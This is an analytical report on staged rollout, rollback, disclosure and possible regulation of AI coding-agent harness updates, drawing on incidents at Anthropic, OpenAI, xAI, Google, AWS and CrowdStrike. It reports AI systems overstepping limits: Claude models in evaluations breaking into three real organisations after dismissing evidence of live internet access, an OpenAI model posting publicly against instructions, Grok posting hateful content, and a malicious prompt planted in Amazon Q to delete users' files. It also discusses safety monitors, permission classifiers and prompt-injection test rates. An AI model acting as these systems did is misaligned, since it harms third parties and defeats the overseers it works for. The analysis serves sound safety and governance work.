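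One day at 1% rollout without a reported fault is weak evidence that the update is safe. A fault that would affect 50 users a day at full rollout would affect, on average, three or four during a week at 1%. By the end of that week, the chance that the fault has occurred rises to 97%, and the chance that someone has reported it rises to 50%.

These figures assume that the old version never deletes files this way. If it already did so in one session out of 4,000, a single report would not show that the new version was worse. Detecting a doubling of that rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, would take about 66,000 sessions on the new version. With 10% of sessions on the new version and the rest on the old one for comparison, that would take nearly a week. A staged rollout is therefore much better at catching new, conspicuous failures than a modest rise in a familiar one.

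The usual error measures also miss much of what an agent can do wrong. If an agent force-pushes over a colleague's work, the command produces no error. A harness maker would need to watch other signs, such as how often users interrupt the agent or undo its work, and how often the permission classifier blocks an action. Even these are ambiguous, because a fall in blocked actions could mean the agent has become more careful or the classifier weaker.

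### Stages in existing harnesses

Besides a week of use by maintainers, Google's rules for Gemini CLI require a release manager to review each preview before it moves to the stable channel. The manager must complete seven manual checks, look for a rise in tool errors and confirm that the version's evaluation results are within the usual range. A failure at any of these steps stops the promotion.

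The manual checks mostly establish that the program works. The manager logs in, asks for a joke and has the agent create a file, but doesn't test whether the agent asks for permission or respects a refusal. Google also requires a "bug bash", an organised hunt for faults, before its most newsworthy launches. An unpublicised change to a permission rule might not get one, even though it could be riskier than a heavily advertised feature.

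People choose whether to install the preview, so those who do are not a random sample. They may be more experienced than other users or prefer different permission modes. A difference in errors between the two channels could therefore come from the users as well as the versions.

OpenClaw's maintainers usually test a build on a beta channel first, but the documentation allows them to publish directly to the stable channel when needed. This exception is useful for an urgent security fix, but a team in a hurry could also use it to skip the soak period.

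Claude Code users on the default release channel get each version about a week before those on the stable channel, whereas a staged release usually starts with a small group. Anthropic can still limit individual features through server-side switches, and it has promised soak periods for changes that might make the agent less capable.

### OpenAI's long-running model

In July 2026, OpenAI described how it restarted the internal release of its long-running model. It had paused access after limited, monitored use revealed failures that its tests had missed. During the pause, it turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions. In the harness, it added a monitor that reviews the whole session instead of one action at a time, and that can pause the work and alert the user. It also gave users a clearer view of what the agent had done.

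OpenAI then recreated, with the new safeguards in place, a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

The replay is modest evidence that the safeguards work. OpenAI published no counts. It also built the safeguards after studying incidents like the ones it replayed, so they might do worse on unfamiliar failures. The model doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some sessions may have gone better by luck. The case for starting with a small release is stronger, because OpenAI found the problems while few people had access and could stop all use at once.

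The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. Each adjustment is a harness update that could let more unwanted actions through. OpenAI could check for this by rerunning the same recreated sessions.

### Changes that do not look like releases

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike already released its software in stages. New versions of its sensor, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks, went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone. Customers could also stay one or two versions behind. However, CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that neither protection covered content updates, the files that define which behaviour the sensor looks for.

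At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a content update that crashed Windows computers. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, which protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair those that had already crashed. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million devices were affected, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, and hospitals and airlines had serious disruptions. CrowdStrike didn't report about 99% of its Windows sensors back online until 29 July.

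CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a content definition that listed 21 inputs when the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier files accepted any value for the last input, so the sensor never read it. One of the July additions required a specific value, and the sensor crashed when it tried to read the missing input. The automatic validator did not catch the problem because it was also built for 21 inputs. CrowdStrike had trusted the update partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked, but none of them had tested the 21st input.

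CrowdStrike classed the file as configuration data, not code, but it could still crash a computer. If the first stage had covered 1% of the affected computers, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases content in stages to progressively larger groups of computers, with a waiting period after each stage, and customers can choose when and where they receive it.

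Pinning the client version of an agent harness doesn't hold back changes to server-side prompts, feature flags or classifier rules. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues, describes a change to a caching configuration at Google that engineers were fairly sure was harmless. They applied it everywhere at once, and it took YouTube down for 13 minutes.

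An attacker got code that nobody at Amazon had approved into a release of the company's Q extension for VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says that an access token with overly broad permissions let the attacker add the code to the extension's public repository. AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the code ran when the extension started and was meant to call Amazon's command-line agent. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025) says its commands were intended to delete users' files and cloud resources.

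AWS's release process did not stop the attacker's code from shipping in version 1.84.0, but a syntax error kept it from working. A staged rollout might not have revealed the broken code, because it did nothing visible. If the code had worked, releasing it to a small group first would have reduced the number of people who lost files. It would have been safer to have a second person compare the release with the previous one, including any text meant for a model. AWS withdrew the version, but copies already on users' machines still contained the code, so AWS had to ask people to remove them.

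Mistakes in a test environment's settings can also cause harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models were supposed to attack fictional targets. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in a partner's environment had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations.

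Anthropic discovered the fault in late July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January, so the fault had gone unnoticed for about six months. Checking the connection before the tests, or watching the logs while they ran, could have exposed it much sooner.

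Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor each run so they can end it. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet rather than say there is none, because that claim can turn out to be false. Anthropic has restarted its tests under these rules but kept some high-risk training environments paused for manual review.

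In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to a model failure. It revised this view in September, after finding that the models had dismissed evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their task. Anthropic still believes that a properly isolated environment would have prevented the incidents. But isolation would not have changed the models' tendencies, so an investigator who finds a harness fault should still look for a fault in the model.

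### Why going back is hard

Hilton (2017) writes in *Reliable releases and rollbacks* that "rollbacks are normal" at Google. A team that suspects a fault in a new release restores the old version first and investigates afterwards. Engineers who instead try to patch the new version under pressure often fail to fix the problem or make it worse. Hilton also recommends a practice rollback if a team hasn't done one for a few weeks, since it's better to discover that the procedure is broken while the current release is working.

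Google can roll back Gemini CLI without building anything, by pointing the label for the stable channel at an earlier version. New installations then get that version, but this doesn't by itself replace the copies people already have. A company that runs a website can change the software on its own servers, but a harness maker also has to deal with programs, files and sessions on other people's machines.

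Claude Code changes version only when it next starts, so a session left open on a faulty version can keep running it for days. Replacing the program while a session is running is also risky. Anthropic warns that on shared network storage, upgrading in place can delete files that sessions on other machines are still using, causing those sessions to crash.

Walcer and colleagues advise matching the risk of a remedy to the severity of the problem. The company can let sessions finish if an update merely wastes tokens, but stopping them is worth the lost work if the update has disabled deny rules. They also recommend a "big red button", a simple action that reverses a change in an emergency. For a harness, this can be a server-side switch, which can turn off a feature without users installing anything. Such switches make changes harder to trace, but they may also be the fastest way to undo one.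 They won't reach users who have turned off feature-flag fetching.

Saved settings cause a different problem. Suppose version 50 of a harness starts storing the user's deny rules in a new format that version 49 can't read. After a rollback to version 49, the agent might ignore the rules and do something the user had forbidden. Hilton describes a solution for databases that would also work here. Version 50 would be able to read the new format but keep writing the old one, and version 51 would start writing the new one. If version 51 fails, users can safely return to version 50. But when the harness runs on users' own machines, some users will have skipped version 50, so the rollback has to install version 50 rather than the version they had before.

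An agent's memories are harder to repair. If a faulty version of the harness recorded that a project's tests can be skipped, the older version restored by a rollback can still read that note and may follow it too. Labelling each memory with the harness version that wrote it would at least let engineers find and remove the suspect ones.

Because users update at different times, anything on the server has to work with several client versions at once. If a new system prompt refers to a tool that older clients lack, agents on those clients may try to use it anyway. Hilton suggests assuming that any service could roll back one version. A team that needs a feature from another service's next version should therefore wait until that service is two versions ahead of its current one.

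A rollback can also leave a model without the harness version it needs. Anthropic notes that a new model can require a newer version of Claude Code than the stable channel offers. In October 2026, Google's *Preview release* (2026) said that Gemini CLI had not been optimised for Gemini 4 Argon, and directed users of that model to Antigravity, another Google harness. If a company rolls back the harness after launching a model, it may have to withdraw the model as well or leave users with an untested pairing.

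Rolling back an update may reopen a security hole. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in software that powers Amazon Q's plugins. In versions before 1.65.0, if a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, commands in the project's settings files could run automatically. Anyone who rolled back to a version before 1.65.0 to escape a later bug would be exposed again. The vendor can avoid this by adding the security fix to the older version. Gemini CLI's release process, for example, lets a maintainer apply a single fix to the preview and stable versions separately. This is easier when the fix is a small, separate change rather than part of a large release.

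A rollback changes what the agent does next, but it can't undo a push or recall an email the agent has already sent. During OpenAI's limited trial, the long-running model posted a result on a public GitHub page, although its instructions were to post only to Slack. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same public benchmark had already seen the method and used it.

After a rollback, the company still has to find out which sessions the fault affected, which can be a large job. When Anthropic searched for models that had reached the internet, it missed a set of transcripts the first time and later searched about 481 million transcripts. Engineers can narrow such a search considerably if the harness records the version, flags and settings with every session.

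### Pinning a version or updating automatically

Automatic updates deliver both security fixes and new faults quickly. Version pinning protects users from new faults in the client but leaves old ones in place. As a compromise, organisations can set a range of approved versions in Claude Code. They can also turn off background updates while leaving manual ones available, or turn off both.

A minimum version keeps out releases with known security holes, but it can also prevent a rollback, because Claude Code's updater will not install any version below the minimum. An organisation that raises the minimum with every release has no earlier version to return to. It would do better to raise the minimum only when a release contains a security fix that its users need.

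Staying a week behind the latest release can protect users from some faults. Anthropic withdrew the sentences on reply length after four days, so a user on a week's delay would probably have avoided them, provided the text shipped with the client. The caching bug lasted 15 days and took Anthropic more than a week to confirm, so the stable channel might not have kept it out. Delay also leaves users exposed after a security fix is published, because attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack people who haven't installed it.

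Automatic updates on a slightly delayed channel seem sensible for most individual users, provided urgent security fixes arrive at once. An organisation whose agents can reach live systems has more reason to set a version range and let a small group of its own staff update first. Pinning a version is most useful for unattended jobs, where nobody would notice a change in the agent's behaviour. Someone still has to schedule updates, or the job will eventually run on a version with well-known security vulnerabilities.

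Customers can pin only the parts of a harness that its maker lets them pin. CrowdStrike customers who kept their sensor one or two versions behind still received the faulty content if they ran version 7.11 or later, because the version setting didn't cover content updates. A harness maker could close the same gap by letting customers hold back server-side prompts and flags too. It would then have to support many more combinations of versions, prompts and flags, and it would still need an emergency switch that overrides the pin.

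## Telling users and the public

Customers need to know what a harness update changes before they can decide whether to hold it back. Often only the harness maker has this information, and four groups need different parts of it.

| Audience | What they need to know | When they need it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | What the agent may now do without asking, and how to restore the old setting | Before their first session under the new rule |
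| Administrators | Which settings control the change, and whether their existing policies still hold | Early enough to test the change and set a policy |
| Outside evaluators | The exact version, model and settings behind a result | Whenever someone publishes a result |
| The public | What went wrong, whom it affected and why | Soon after an incident |

Few companies publish all of this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 AI agents. Developers had published a system card for the agent itself in only four cases. They disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents and no data from outside testers for 23.

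### Two changes of default

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, and most users kept the new default despite a dialog explaining the change and later notices at startup. They may have agreed with the change or closed the dialog without reading it. Some users who complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent had probably seen the dialog but not connected it to what they noticed. A notice that describes what may get worse helps these users more than one that explains the reason for the change, such as shorter waits.

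Anthropic gave people much more information about the August change to auto mode. It announced the change a week ahead, published its test data and showed users a notice in the product. Enterprise customers had longer to prepare, at most about seven weeks, because the new default applied to them by 28 September.

The announcement was less helpful to people who read every prompt. In March, Anthropic had called auto mode "arguably a regression" for them, but it did not repeat this in August, when the change was about to affect them. In October, it announced the same default for most of its other apps in a note at the top of the August article, where few earlier readers would look, though it also planned to email Enterprise administrators.

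### One line among dozens

Most harness updates get only an entry in a changelog, the list of changes in each version. Claude Code's changelog for 9 November 2026 lists 29 additions and changes. Some are minor, such as two recommended typefaces and a reworded upgrade button, but two reduce the permission prompts for mods, which are add-ons that Claude can write during a session. In auto mode, mods now turn on without a prompt, even where an administrator has restricted unsandboxed commands or network domains. A mod's tool calls also no longer raise a permission prompt, even if a user's rule requires one. Deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply.

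Together, the two entries suggest that an agent in auto mode can write an add-on, switch it on and call tools through it without anyone seeing a prompt. Wei and colleagues advised against something very similar, recommending that an agent never gain authority to use a capability just by creating it. The permission classifier may still review the add-on or its calls, but Anthropic doesn't mention this in either entry.

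According to an entry from 31 October, settings fetched from Anthropic's servers now apply without an approval prompt on Team and Enterprise accounts. This affects anyone whose employer manages Claude Code centrally, and developers who relied on the prompt to learn about new hooks have apparently lost it. The next entry is a cosmetic change that displays the word "ultrathink" in rainbow colours. On 4 November Anthropic removed a fix that had kept the model's earlier thinking when users resumed certain older conversations. Anthropic did not mention any possible effect on the agent's behaviour, although lost reasoning had made Claude forgetful that spring.

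Security fixes are harder to find because the changelog page collapses long lists of bug fixes. In spring 2026 Anthropic fixed a fault that let shell commands run outside the sandbox without a permission prompt. It listed the fix just before a correction to the message that confirms an effort setting. The entry doesn't list the affected versions, so users can't tell whether their past sessions were at risk.

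OpenAI's notes for Codex have similar problems. According to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects them, version 0.170.0 fixed "permission updates and child threads losing existing sandbox restrictions". A child thread is a session started from another session, such as a subagent's. Some agents may therefore have run with fewer limits than their users had set, but OpenAI listed this as an ordinary bug fix, just above one for duplicate search results. For versions 0.167.1 and 0.169.1, it only pointed to the code changes, which most users can't read.

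Both companies also write good entries. On 6 November Anthropic changed auto mode for people who turn off telemetry or feature flags. It explained who the change affects, what happens to actions the server can't check, and which variable restores the old behaviour. A week later OpenAI was equally clear about a rule that keeps a project's configuration disabled in untrusted folders. Both changes could have broken users' scripts, which gives a company a reason to explain them well. Removing a prompt breaks nothing, so fewer people will ask about it.

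A separate heading for changes to permissions, subagents and data access would help and would take little work. Anthropic already writes a weekly digest for Claude Code. The edition for 1–5 June 2026 covers versions 2.1.158 to 2.1.165 but features only four changes, including auto mode becoming available on three cloud platforms. People are more likely to read a list of four changes than a list of 29, but the shorter list helps only if it includes the right ones.

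### Who publishes the prompt

Publishing a system prompt lets outsiders read edits to it directly, rather than rely on the company's description in a changelog. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that only two of nine AI companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their deployed models.

Anthropic has published system prompts since August 2024, but only for the Claude website and mobile apps, and without the descriptions of the model's tools. Outsiders have had to capture Claude Code's prompt themselves, as Willison describes doing in October 2025 in *55 posts tagged “system-prompts”*. When Anthropic launched Claude Code 2.0, its announcement focused on checkpoints and a VS Code extension. An outsider's comparison, *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes*, revealed the new rules against destructive Git commands. Such comparisons should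 be easier now that Claude Code records the system prompt in local transcripts.

The institute's finding that OpenAI has "no transparency" on prompts is misleading for coding agents, because OpenAI publishes Codex's instructions in a public repository. It doesn't publish the prompt for its chatbot, whereas Anthropic publishes its chatbot's prompt but not its coding agent's. In the Codex instructions, Willison found a line telling GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins or raccoons unless they were relevant.

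### Grok's prompts

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began publishing prompts after its chatbot Grok misbehaved in public. Grok replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025 it briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt.

The same explanation followed a more serious incident in May. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, someone edited Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement two days later, xAI acknowledged that the edit had bypassed its review process but did not name the person responsible. Grok had also questioned the Holocaust death toll. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether the same edit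 had caused this.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change. xAI also promised to add checks to stop employees from editing a prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to catch bad answers that automated systems missed. Anthropic had already been publishing its own prompts for nine months, although Neowin called xAI the first frontier AI company to make such prompts public.

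Less than two months later, at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that Grok depended on. The update unexpectedly added old instructions to Grok's prompt. Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI said it had noticed the responses on the morning of 8 July, so the faulty version apparently kept running for at least three hours after that.

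xAI traced the behaviour by ablation to three instructions. One told Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to reflect the tone of a post and reply like a human. xAI concluded that they had led Grok to put engagement ahead of its values and to repeat hateful views already present in a thread.

The checks promised in May were meant for people editing the prompt, but this fault came from a change to the surrounding code. The published prompts didn't help either, because the line about political correctness had never appeared in them, as Willison points out in *14 posts tagged “grok”*. Two days before xAI gave its explanation, he had read the public repository and guessed that two other lines were responsible. An incomplete record can therefore mislead an outside investigator. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically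 whenever it deployed a new prompt, instead of by hand.

He also quotes Ian Bicking's objection that a system prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into such behaviour. If Bicking is right, xAI's explanation left out an important cause, the model itself.

xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt. On 15 July it described two more faults. When asked for its surname, Grok searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme, and when asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. xAI published the lines it had added to correct both, so readers could compare the problem with the remedy.

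xAI later slowed or stopped publishing its prompts. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI with releasing prompts "regularly", but gave the repository's last update as December 2025. It seems unlikely that xAI had nothing new to publish for half a year, since it had changed Grok's prompts several times in one month. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, xAI (2025) counts system prompts among its safeguards but doesn't list them among the information it may publish.

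In the same month, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's coding agent, could upload the entire folder they ran it in to the company's cloud storage. One user saw it upload SSH keys and a password database. xAI said it had kept data by default during the early beta, except for users with a zero-retention arrangement. It turned this off, promised to delete the data and released the harness's code, including its prompts. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, confirmed that the upload function he examined now only returned an error. But xAI had released the code without its history, so he couldn't see how the feature had developed. Nor can anyone tell from public code whether a company has deleted data from its servers. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the uploads happened.

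Anthropic's April account of the Claude Code regressions is a better model. It gave the date of each change, the models affected, the versions containing two of the fixes, and why the company's tests had missed the problems. However, Anthropic published it 50 days after the first of the three changes. Companies mostly publish such accounts by choice. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the definition covers events such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, and none of these cases appears to qualify.

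### Which version was tested

A safety score applies to a model in a particular harness with particular settings. When Anthropic published the prompt-injection tests that Trajectory Labs ran in July 2026, it named Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July. It also gave the permission modes and the reasoning effort, which was "max" for GPT-5.6 Sol and high for the Claude models. Both harnesses used browser tools built by Trajectory Labs, so the results don't cover the safeguards in Anthropic's or OpenAI's own browser extensions.

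When the results appeared on 7 August, Anthropic had to add a footnote saying that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. The 5.83% success rate against Codex therefore applied to a version of the reviewer that OpenAI had already updated. By mid-November, Codex had reached version 0.170.0 and Claude Code 2.1.322. Without the version numbers, someone reading the comparison then might have thought it was current.

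A version number doesn't cover components that run on a server, as Claude Code's permission classifier often does. An evaluator should therefore also record the date and, if possible, which classifier was in use. Anthropic revised its classifier during the months of the tester experiment, but did not identify which version it was describing when it reported that the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands.

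Settings can matter just as much. OpenAI explains that Auto-review works only when Codex is set to ask for approvals, so it has nothing to review if the approval policy is "never". Two people could test the same version of Codex and get different results because Auto-review ran in only one of the tests.

### Attackers, rivals and unread notices

An attacker who had a classifier's exact instructions could try different wordings against a copy until one got through, so a company has good reason to keep those instructions private, along with any flaws it hasn't fixed. But this doesn't justify vague release notes. Codex's code is public, so an attacker can study the sandbox fix directly, while a user who skims a list of bug fixes may not realise that older versions are risky.

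Companies can also report test results without revealing the attacks. Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs withheld attacks from Anthropic, which could still publish the success rates. For more sensitive details, xAI allows for redacting public reports and giving unredacted copies to vetted testers or government agencies.

Rivals copy each other's harnesses. Willison found that Grok Build contains tools ported from Codex and OpenCode, apparently in line with their licences. This is a reason against publishing code and full prompts, but it has little bearing on whether to tell users that the agent can now push code without asking, since a rival could learn that by running the program.

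The most serious objection to frequent notices is that people ignore them. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and more dialogs would probably make them less attentive. A company should therefore interrupt users only when an update lets the agent do something new without asking, sends data somewhere new or makes mistakes harder to undo. It should interrupt them for the change to mods but not for the advice on typefaces.

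Many users would still click past the notice, but it would be useful because a few attentive readers can warn everyone else or persuade the company to reverse the change. However, a notice protects only the people who act on it or hear from someone who did, so it can't justify a default that is unsafe for those who never read it.

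## Do harness updates need rules of their own?

A notice tells people about a change that the harness maker has already decided to ship. Rules for harness updates would apply to the decision itself. The argument for such rules has four premises:

1. Some harness updates change behaviour that matters for safety.
2. Reviews triggered by new models miss some of these updates.
3. Ordinary software testing also misses some of them.
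4. A separate process would catch enough of them to justify its cost and delay.

A few good examples are enough to show that harmful updates exist and that current checks can miss them. It is harder to establish whether a new process would be worth the effort, because that depends on quantities nobody has published.

### Do updates affect safety?

The best evidence that harness updates may not need their own rules comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both without a harness and in three different ones. The benchmarks covered bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Across 60,112 scored answers, two of the harnesses lowered the average safety score by only 0.8 percentage points each. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with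 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. If adding a whole harness makes so little difference, updating one should usually make even less.

However, the other harness lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra bad answer in every 14. It split each question among subagents and often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions, so part of the fall may reflect a change in what the test measured. On sycophancy, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in this harness and Meta's Llama 4 did 18.8 points better, a difference that averaging the models' scores would hide. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test, much as Lee and colleagues did after their chemistry experiments.

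These benchmarks grade answers rather than actions. An update that lets an agent push code without asking increases the damage the agent can do, even if the model scores well on sycophancy. A harness update can therefore make an agent less safe. Researchers have measured large differences between some harnesses, but not how often ordinary releases have this effect.

### What existing checks miss

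Model review can miss a harmful harness update, even though companies release new models often and test them in the current harness. Two of the three faulty changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 were introduced and removed between the releases of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The third shipped with Opus 4.7, and testing before the launch didn't catch it. Those faults affected quality, but a faulty permission rule could also go unnoticed in the same way.

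Current policies and laws also leave it unclear whether most harness updates need a new assessment. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of methods for validating agents, similarly found governance documents fairly clear that makers should control changes and keep evidence, but much less specific about how to turn those duties into working triggers for revalidation. Nobody has counted the harmful updates that model reviews missed, so the case against relying on those reviews rests on a few incidents and a reading of documents.

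Some of the most dangerous updates are also the easiest to test. Ordinary code determines whether a deny rule holds, so a company that ships a fault there has probably skipped a test. But a code test only checks whether the program does what its designers intended, so a harness designed to push every commit automatically would pass. Wei and colleagues add that an edit to one component can cause regressions elsewhere, through its outputs or through data the components share.

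The experiment on Qwen Code makes the limits of software testing the best-measured part of the argument. But the experiment measured quality, so extending its findings to safety takes some judgement.

### Would a separate process pay for itself?

In principle, a review is worthwhile if:

chance of harm × chance of catching it × harm avoided > cost of review + cost of delay

Suppose a paired comparison costs $8,700, the low end of the earlier estimate for long tasks, and catches half of all harmful updates. Leaving aside the cost of delay, if one update in 100 is harmful, testing every update pays only when each harmful one would do at least $1.74 million of damage. If one in ten is harmful, the threshold falls to $174,000. Testing only the riskiest updates is therefore much easier to justify than testing all of them. Harness makers have not published the real figures, so these assumptions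 rest mostly on judgement.

Akhtyamov's simulation in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) offers some evidence that a review can work. The simulated agent decided which people and companies a lender should investigate. Whenever the rules changed, a program proposed edits to the agent's harness. A gate accepted an edit only if it clearly reduced errors on past cases and turned no more than 0.5% of the agent's previously correct decisions into errors. Over 90 runs, the gate accepted 144 of 7,449 edits, and none of the 144 increased errors on held-out cases.

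Akhtyamov also tried a simpler check, which accepted any edit that would have reduced the errors people had recently noticed. It accepted 550 edits, and 309 of them made the agent worse. In the simulation, staff reviewed every case the agent flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so they saw all its false alarms and few of its misses. Edits that made the agent flag less therefore looked like improvements. The gate rejected one such edit, which would have removed 287 false alarms but turned 864 of 6,696 correct decisions into wrong ones. Harness makers face a similar temptation, because users notice every needless permission prompt but may never learn of a dangerous action that got through.

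After the most drastic rule change, the gate blocked the correct repair in half the runs because it counted random errors as regressions. Doubling the tolerance to 1% solved this. When Akhtyamov had the gate test edits against the old rules, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the correct one 470 times. If a company deliberately changes what its agent may do, its old tests could likewise reject correct updates. The company should settle the new rule first and then test the update against it.

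The simulation used no language model, and the list of possible repairs always included the right one. The held-out cases also closely resembled those the gate used, so the absence of harmful edits is a weak result, as Akhtyamov acknowledges. The experiment is best read as showing that a gate can work, and a company can't use it to estimate how many bad updates its own gate would catch.

### Delay, fatigue, small projects and home-made changes

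The most urgent practical objection is that security fixes would have to wait while attackers exploited the flaw. Makers can avoid this with a fast route, in which they run only the essential checks before release and complete the review afterwards. But engineers with a deadline will be tempted to call ordinary changes urgent, and releasing quickly has its own risks, as when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed customers' computers in 2024. An emergency update should therefore repair a known flaw or remove a permission, and never add a feature. Publishing the share of updates that take the fast route would help outsiders notice if that route became the normal one.

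Reviewers may also tire of approving changes, just as users tire of permission prompts. Codex's release rate implies about 92 code changes a week, and anyone who had to approve them all would soon start skimming. Fu and colleagues propose running regression tests on every harness change but requiring human approval only for those that affect permissions, network access, credentials, deployment or human review. If one change in 20 did so, a Codex reviewer would see about five a week. That proportion is a guess, but a company could easily measure its own.

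Better information would also help reviewers. In *HarnessX* (2026), a system for building and automatically improving harnesses, every proposed edit comes with supporting evidence and a list of tasks it might put at risk. A reviewer can then check a specific prediction instead of just reading the changed code. The system in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) automatically reverses an edit if the predicted fixes don't appear. This is useful, but an edit can produce the predicted fix and still weaken a safeguard. A company could measure reviewer fatigue directly by occasionally adding a harmful change to the review queue, as Anthropic's research vendor did with dangerous commands.

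Small and open-source developers have the strongest case that rules would cost too much. A project with three volunteers can't spend thousands of dollars comparing versions, and a rule that required it would favour the largest companies. Exempting small projects completely is also unattractive, because their users may already have less protection. OpenCode, for example, has no sandbox. A reasonable compromise would be to ask every maker for the cheap measures: code tests of the deny rules, an earlier version to return to, and release notes that list changes to permissions. Whether a maker must also run more expensive tests could depend on how many people use the harness and what it can access.

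Finally, rules for makers wouldn't cover changes that users and their agents make themselves. The system in *BOXBOX* (2026) edits its own harness while it tries to make software run faster. Its edits, which no maker could have tested in advance, included a prompt rule about repeating measurements, longer waits for commands and a new trigger for compaction.

This limits what the rules can achieve, but it is a weak argument against having them, since people who edit their own settings have at least chosen the change. Makers can also put the permission rules where the agent can't edit them. Akhtyamov would send an agent's own edits through the gate and log each decision before the edit takes effect. Even this wouldn't cover changes that the company hosting the model can make to it while the harness stays the same.

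### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already adapted its rules to software that keeps changing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the agency evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Changes generally need a new submission. A 2022 law lets makers include a predetermined change control plan in certain applications and then make the planned changes without submitting each one.

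FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, give the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their impact. The maker should list each change separately and set the pass criteria in advance, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a law firm's account of draft guidance for all devices. If a change fails its criteria, FDA recommends that the maker record the failure and not release the change, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) notes. FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests and how users will be told about updates, according to *Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

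*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, was updated under such a plan. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original for how often it detects the disease in patients who have it and how often it correctly clears patients who don't. No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

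A harness maker could write a similar plan for shortening its system prompt. The plan might allow any cut that lowers the safety score by no more than two points in a paired test. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) calls these plans the "regulatory hinge" for medical agents that change after approval.

The EU AI Act has a related rule on "substantial modifications" to high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that these are changes that the maker did not plan for in its first assessment and that affect the system's compliance or intended purpose. Akhtyamov argues that a harness with a fixed set of permitted edits and a fixed gate could keep its changes within the plan. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the plan must be. The rule would rarely apply to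 ordinary coding agents, since they wouldn't usually count as high-risk.

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect in several ways. Fibresolve does one job with a right answer, while people use a coding agent for thousands of jobs, and no pair of percentages could summarise its safety. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that plans cover only changes the maker can foresee, but harness makers often add features they hadn't thought of a few months earlier. The maker of a general-purpose agent may also want blanket permission for new uses and for unrestricted replacement of the model, but a plan can give neither, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

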